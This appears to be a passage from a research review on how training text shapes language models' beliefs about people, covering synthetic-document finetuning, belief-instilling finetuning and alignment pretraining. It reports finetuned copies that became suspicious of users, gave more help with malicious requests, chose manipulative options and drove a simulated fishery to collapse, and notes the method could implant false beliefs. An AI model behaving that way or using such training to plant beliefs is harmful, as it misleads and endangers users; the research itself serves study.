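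Post-training could explain several of these results. The models were kind toward whistleblowers and harsh toward silent colleagues, as we might expect if training rewarded approval of good conduct. Gemma's ratings of virtue also exceeded its internal signal, as they might if post-training had changed its answers more than its reading of the story. The large differences between developers' models also suggest an effect of post-training, since the developers presumably train on much of the same web text. But developers also select and filter that text differently, and the differences in cooperation are in how the models play games, not what they expect of people.

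Wu and Shi planned to compare the tuned Gemma with its base version on the wish to harm, but the base model's ratings were too close together for the comparison to be informative. Its average ratings for stories with opposite motives differed by only about half a point, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points for the tuned version.

The base model's internal signal for a wish to harm was between −0.40 and −0.31, on a scale where 0 marks stories with the opposite motive. This was no higher than the tuned model's signal, which is weak evidence against the idea that the base model was suspicious of Dr Bauer and that post-training removed the suspicion. However, only two of the layers the researchers examined in the base model passed their checks for this motive, and none passed for self-interest or concern for others.

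The base model's prompt may also have affected the result. It included four example ratings from an unrelated survey to show the model how to answer. One gave a score of 2 out of 6 to the statement that a neighbour had lent his ladder to annoy the family, which could have encouraged the model to give low ratings for malice.

Tuned models' charitable view of people could come from written language, from post-training or from both, and evidence from other base models doesn't show which. Base models predict people's choices in long games better than tuned models do, but the published correlations don't show whether either kind of model expects too much kindness.

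Future studies could separate charity toward people from approval of what they do by asking models and people to explain acts that most of us disapprove of, such as keeping a lost wallet. A model with a charitable view of people should mention hardship or confusion more often than human respondents do. If it mentions greed more often, as Gemma's treatment of the silent employee suggests it might, its kindness toward whistleblowers is weak evidence of how it views people in general.

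## Whether changing the text changes what a model expects of people

A match between a corpus and a model's output can't show that the corpus caused the output, because developers choose a model's text, size and training methods together. Researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's expectations change. Two studies have done this with text about people, but both started from tuned models. A third changed pretraining text, but only the text about AI.

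### Four descriptions of the same users

Kumar and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They took 1,625 scenarios, each combining a person's role with a task for an AI assistant, from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. For each scenario, a language model wrote roughly eight sets of four documents, in formats such as news articles, research papers and forum threads. The documents in a set shared a task, a setting and a format but differed in the motive they gave for most AI use: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or just getting the task done.

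One set of policy briefs is about researchers who use an assistant to survey their field. In the prosocial version, they want to make the findings accessible to peers and practitioners to benefit the public. In the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence, mislead funders and try to disadvantage rival groups.

Each motive had its own corpus of 12,358 training documents, about 11 million words. For each corpus, the researchers trained three separate copies of Qwen3-32B, a tuned model, to allow for chance differences between training runs. This method is called synthetic-document finetuning because the generated documents present a claim about the world as true. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a tuned Olmo 3.1 model.

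The antisocial copies of Qwen agreed 98% of the time with the documents' claim that most users are exploiters, compared with 7% for the original model. Their trust scores for AI users fell to 1.0, the lowest possible on a five-point scale. Their scores for people in general also fell, from 4.0 to 1.7, although the documents were only about AI users.

On a longer version of the questionnaire that Lopez-Sola and colleagues used, the antisocial copies also rated the world as less good and less safe than the original model did, while the prosocial copies rated it as better and safer. The Olmo copies differed in the same direction. On scales from 0 to 5, the prosocial copies averaged 2.8 for "good" and 2.5 for "safe", and the antisocial copies averaged 2.1 and 1.4.

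### Bad intent in ordinary requests

The clearest result comes from 300 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The models judged whether the person making each request had positive, neutral or negative intentions. The antisocial copies attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. For ambiguous requests, the antisocial copies did so 99% of the time and the other models at most 23%.

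Unlike most tests of a model's opinion of people, this one has a right answer. The designers wrote the benign requests to have no bad intent, so the antisocial copies were 78 points too harsh on them. The researchers also showed the models five earlier requests from the same user as evidence about that person. The antisocial copies were equally suspicious of the ambiguous requests whether the earlier ones had kind or exploitative purposes. The copies trained on the other three corpora were 26 to 29 points more suspicious after an exploitative history than after a kind one.

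The antisocial copies expected worse of users in general than the original model did, but they also gave more help with malicious requests. On a scale from 0 (refusing) to 1 (helping fully), they scored 0.27 on these requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

### Money sent and money expected

The trust games gave less consistent results. The model played the sender and started with $10. The researchers separately asked how much it would expect back if it sent all $10.

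The antisocial copies of Qwen expected less back than the prosocial copies and sent less to people. But when the models knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour, both sets of copies sent more than the original model. The original sent an unfamiliar person $1.54 on average, the antisocial copies sent $3.47 and the prosocial copies sent more than that. The original model expected $11.30 back from its $10, while the antisocial copies expected $9.73, a small loss. The money sent, taken alone, would suggest that documents about exploiters had made the model more trusting, even though the antisocial copies expected less back than the original.

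The fall in expected returns is also uncertain. The antisocial copies' average of $9.73 has a standard error of $1.42, so the difference from the original could be due to chance. When the other player is a user of AI, the fall is clearer, from $10.60 to $7.04.

The amounts Olmo sent fit the theory better. The prosocial copies sent a stranger $3.40, the original model $2.30 and the antisocial copies $1.10. But the expected return was lower for the prosocial copies ($12.60) than for the antisocial ones ($13.20). The gap is small and may mean only that the training barely changed Olmo's forecast for strangers. This was the study's only forecast of a stranger's conduct, and antisocial training did not reliably make it more pessimistic.

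The models' behaviour also depended on whether they were dealing with a person. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the antisocial copies of Qwen sent that player $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided the return, the antisocial copies sent $7.19. The prosocial copies sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device. The antisocial copies of Olmo also sent more to the device than to the person, but the prosocial copies of Olmo sent the device more than the antisocial copies did.

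### Other explanations for the change

The antisocial documents were unpleasant, and some described assistants helping with unpleasant schemes, so Kumar and colleagues trained further copies of Qwen on other text. One corpus again portrayed users as exploiters but left out, as far as possible, how the assistants behaved. Another described misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers would reject. The table compares the results.

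| Measure | Original model | Exploitative users | Exploitative users, assistants' behaviour left out | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses claim that users are exploiters | 7% | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| Trust in people (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Trust in users of AI (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| Expected back from an unfamiliar person | $11.30 | $9.73 | $8.84 | $7.52 |
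| Sent to an unfamiliar person | $1.54 | $3.47 | $5.14 | $2.90 |

The stated beliefs seem to come from the descriptions of users, since they changed just as much without the assistants and hardly changed with text about misaligned AI. In the forecasts, however, text about misbehaving machines lowered the expected return from a person more than text about exploitative people did. Which text appears to make a model more cynical can therefore depend on whether cynicism is measured with a questionnaire or a forecast.

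Two more corpora told stories of good and bad luck, such as a farmer who loses his blossom to a late frost. Copies trained on the misfortunes did not come to see users as exploiters, and did not attribute bad intent to them as often as the antisocial copies did. They sent less money than the original model, although they expected about as much back. Gloomy text can apparently make a model send less money without lowering what it expects of other people. This matters for judging web corpora because much sad news is about floods and illness, not wrongdoing.

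The training may also have changed the model's own character, and this explanation is harder to rule out. On a personality test, the antisocial copies chose the manipulative option 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original. In a simulated fishery, adding one antisocial copy to four original models led every group to exhaust the fish. Such a model may suspect others because it has learned to play a schemer, and schemers in fiction tend to assume that others are scheming too. Kumar and colleagues tried to undo the change in character by adjusting the models' internal activity, but the models' beliefs about users hardly changed. They accept that this result does not completely rule out the explanation.

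### From AI users to ordinary web text

The effect appeared even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training tokens and ordinary web text made up the rest. Copies trained on this mix endorsed the claim about exploitative users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after web text alone. The 1% consisted of about 130 different documents, each repeated roughly three times. This result concerns beliefs about users, and does not show that so small a share would also lower trust in people generally.

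The synthetic documents stated directly that research had found exploitation to be the main purpose of AI use. A crime report describes one crime and does not claim that most people are criminals, so the experiment does not show that a web corpus with 1% crime news makes a model cynical. It is a better guide to how textbooks that present people as cruel and obedient might influence a model than to how crime reports might.

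All 12,358 documents in a corpus also gave the same main motive. Some of the invented forum users had doubts, but no document concluded that the finding was wrong. On the web, when someone writes that people are selfish, someone else usually disagrees.

Finally, Qwen had already been through pretraining and post-training. The experiment shows that a small amount of later text can change a finished assistant's beliefs, but a base model forms its first expectations of people from trillions of tokens on all subjects. The original Qwen's answers suggest that pretraining need not produce a cynical view of users. When the researchers asked it to divide 100% between possible main motives for AI use, it gave exploitation about 5%. In a smaller survey, five leading models from other developers all chose legitimate personal goals as the most common motive. All of these models had been post-trained,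 however, and that may explain their answers.

### Beliefs that no document states

A model may learn a general belief without reading a general claim. For *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten tuned models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 replies, all written as if by someone with the same belief about themselves. The six beliefs were that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

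The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to choose from for each situation, one for each belief. They focused on types of questions the training had not covered, such as how the speaker would cope with an event or explain it. Before training, the models chose the reply that matched a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected by chance. After training on that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model.

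The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained to sound incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. When they had to choose an answer, these models and the models trained to sound capable got many of the same questions right. When they could say "I don't know" to those same questions, the models trained to sound incapable did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the models trained to sound capable.

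This makes it more plausible that a model could pick up cynicism from thousands of suspicious remarks, even if nobody in the corpus wrote that people are selfish. The beliefs also spread to other people. Questionnaire answers about someone called Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, changed about as much as answers about the speaker. But believing that Jordan feels worthless is different from expecting Jordan to be dishonest. The models' behaviour in trust games did change, but the change depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, not on which belief it was.

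Wu and colleagues also found that the model learned the intended belief less distinctly when they replaced some of the replies with ones expressing a different negative belief than when they used neutral replacements. A web corpus contains many conflicting beliefs, so it may have a much weaker effect than 343 consistent replies.

### Pretraining on different text about AI

The best evidence from pretraining itself is about AI rather than people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI systems. They asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about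 badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens, lowered it to 9%.

The researchers had written the added documents to match these scenarios. On a second set that the documents did not cover, the good examples still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. Giving all the models the same post-training narrowed the gaps but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one with added good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with added bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text.

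This shows that pretraining text can change how a base model expects a type of character to behave, and that post-training may not erase the change. The finding may not apply to people, because a corpus already contains far more about them than about AI assistants, so adding another 1% about people might have much less effect. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the corpus, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

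No published study seems to have pretrained models on different amounts of news, forum or crime text and then measured what the models expect strangers to do. The experiments that removed books or Wikipedia from a corpus, or added text from 4chan, measured toxicity and general ability instead.

### Removing, adding and marking text

A developer could try to make a base model's expectations of people more accurate by removing dark text, adding accounts of ordinary behavior, or labeling each document with its genre.

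In the earlier example, selfish acts were 10% of all acts but took up 50 of the 140 accounts. To bring their share of the text down to 10%, the developer could delete 40 of those 50 accounts or add 360 accounts of decent acts.

Removing dark text requires no new text and directly reduces the overcounting of bad conduct. But the 40 deleted accounts include information about how frauds work and who falls for them, which a model needs to recognise fraud. Filtering out toxic text made models worse at detecting toxicity, and something similar could happen with dishonesty. Removal also depends on a classifier that can tell a report of cruelty from a cruel remark, which current classifiers do badly. The fall from 45% to 31% in the study by Tice and colleagues is only weak support for removing dark text, because their filter also deleted neutral and favourable discussion of AI.

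Adding text worked much better in that study, and it lets the model keep what it has learned about crime. It may also take less text than calculated, since a small number of documents that state a rate outright can change a model's beliefs, as the 1% result for Qwen showed. A few hundred varied and accurate documents about how often people return wallets, help strangers or cheat might change a model's expectations more than thousands of anecdotes would.

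Adding documents about good conduct could make a model expect too much of people. Tice and colleagues wanted their models to choose the bad action as rarely as possible, so no number of good examples would have been too many. But a model that expects everyone to return a lost wallet is also wrong about people, so an accurate set of documents would have to include the employees who never emailed the owner. Someone would also have to choose which studies to believe and which countries to describe, and the same technique could implant a false picture just as easily. Still, the prosocial copies of Qwen recognized bad intent, giving it a probability of at least 87% when a request was malicious, as did every other model in the test.

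Labeling documents by genre is the least destructive choice. If every crime report began with a label, a model could learn that thefts are common in crime reports without expecting them elsewhere. Automatic classifiers already sort web pages by topic and format, so adding the labels would be fairly easy. A user who wanted a realistic forecast could then begin the prompt with the label for reference text.

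Some evidence suggests that labeling text only partly limits what a model learns from it. Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions either as the model's own replies or as examples on a therapy worksheet. In one Llama model, the shift toward the trained belief was 22.0 points with the replies and 11.2 points with the worksheet. The worksheet also kept more than half of the effect in the other two models they tested. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which models adopted claims marked as false in their training documents. Labels in the training text also don't help when a prompt has no label, because the model still has to infer the genre from the mixture in its corpus.

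Adding accurate accounts seems the most promising of the three, but the evidence for it comes from text about AI. Developers don't yet know whether their base models expect too little of people, so they can't know whether the models need a kinder picture of people.

### The missing pretraining experiment

The missing experiment is to train base models from scratch on six versions of one open corpus that differ only in how they portray human conduct. Comparing the resulting models would test the main explanations and remedies.

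| Version | Change to the corpus | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Gives the starting point |
| Less crime | Replaces most crime reports with other news | Tests removal |
| More crime | Doubles crime reports, in place of other news | Tests whether expectations fall |
| More misfortune | Doubles reports of illness and accidents, in place of other news | Separates sad text from text about wrongdoing |
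| Ordinary conduct | Adds accurate accounts of everyday behaviour | Tests addition |
| Marked | Labels each document's genre | Tests marking |

The researchers should replace crime reports with other news, because deleting the reports would also leave the model with less journalism. The replacements should match the originals in length and quality. The researchers should also remove descriptions of the situations they plan to use as tests, including the wallet experiment, so that a model can't recall the results.

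Before training, they would need to measure c, the share of accounts in each version in which someone with a chance to cheat or steal behaves honestly. After training, they would measure m, the model's probability of honest conduct, by having it complete stories about situations in which researchers have observed real people. The effect of the text is then

b = (m_less − m_more) / (c_less − c_more)

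where "less" and "more" refer to the versions with less and more crime. Suppose that c is 65% in the first and 45% in the second, and that m is 58% and 52%. Then b is 6/20, or 0.3, which means that the model's expectations move by 3 points for every 10-point change in the corpus. A value near 1 would mean that the model follows its corpus closely, and a value near 0 that it gets its expectations from somewhere else.

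The researchers should calculate b separately for news reports, forum posts and short stories. If extra crime reports made the model predict worse conduct in all three, that would support the view that models inherit a low opinion of people from their training text. If only its news reports became darker, the extra reports would have changed how the model writes news more than what it predicts about people in general. If the version with more misfortune had the same effect as the one with more crime, the cause would be the mood of the text. None of these results would show that the model's predictions were too harsh, so the researchers would also have to compare m with r, the observed rate, in every version.

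Researchers should test the base models before adding any instructions to the training data, then give all of them the same post-training and test them again. This would show how much of any difference between the base models remains in the assistants.

Each version needs several training runs, because even models trained on the same corpus differ by chance. Suppose their results have a standard deviation of 4 points. With three runs per version, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions is about ±9 points, so the 6-point difference in the example would not be convincing.

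Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for each run. At that rate, three runs of each of the six versions would take 360,000 hours. Researchers could cut this by about 90% if they changed only the last tenth or so of the training text. But Tice and colleagues found that text had a larger effect on their base models when they added it late in training, so the shorter experiment would probably overestimate how much a model's view of people depends on ordinary web text.
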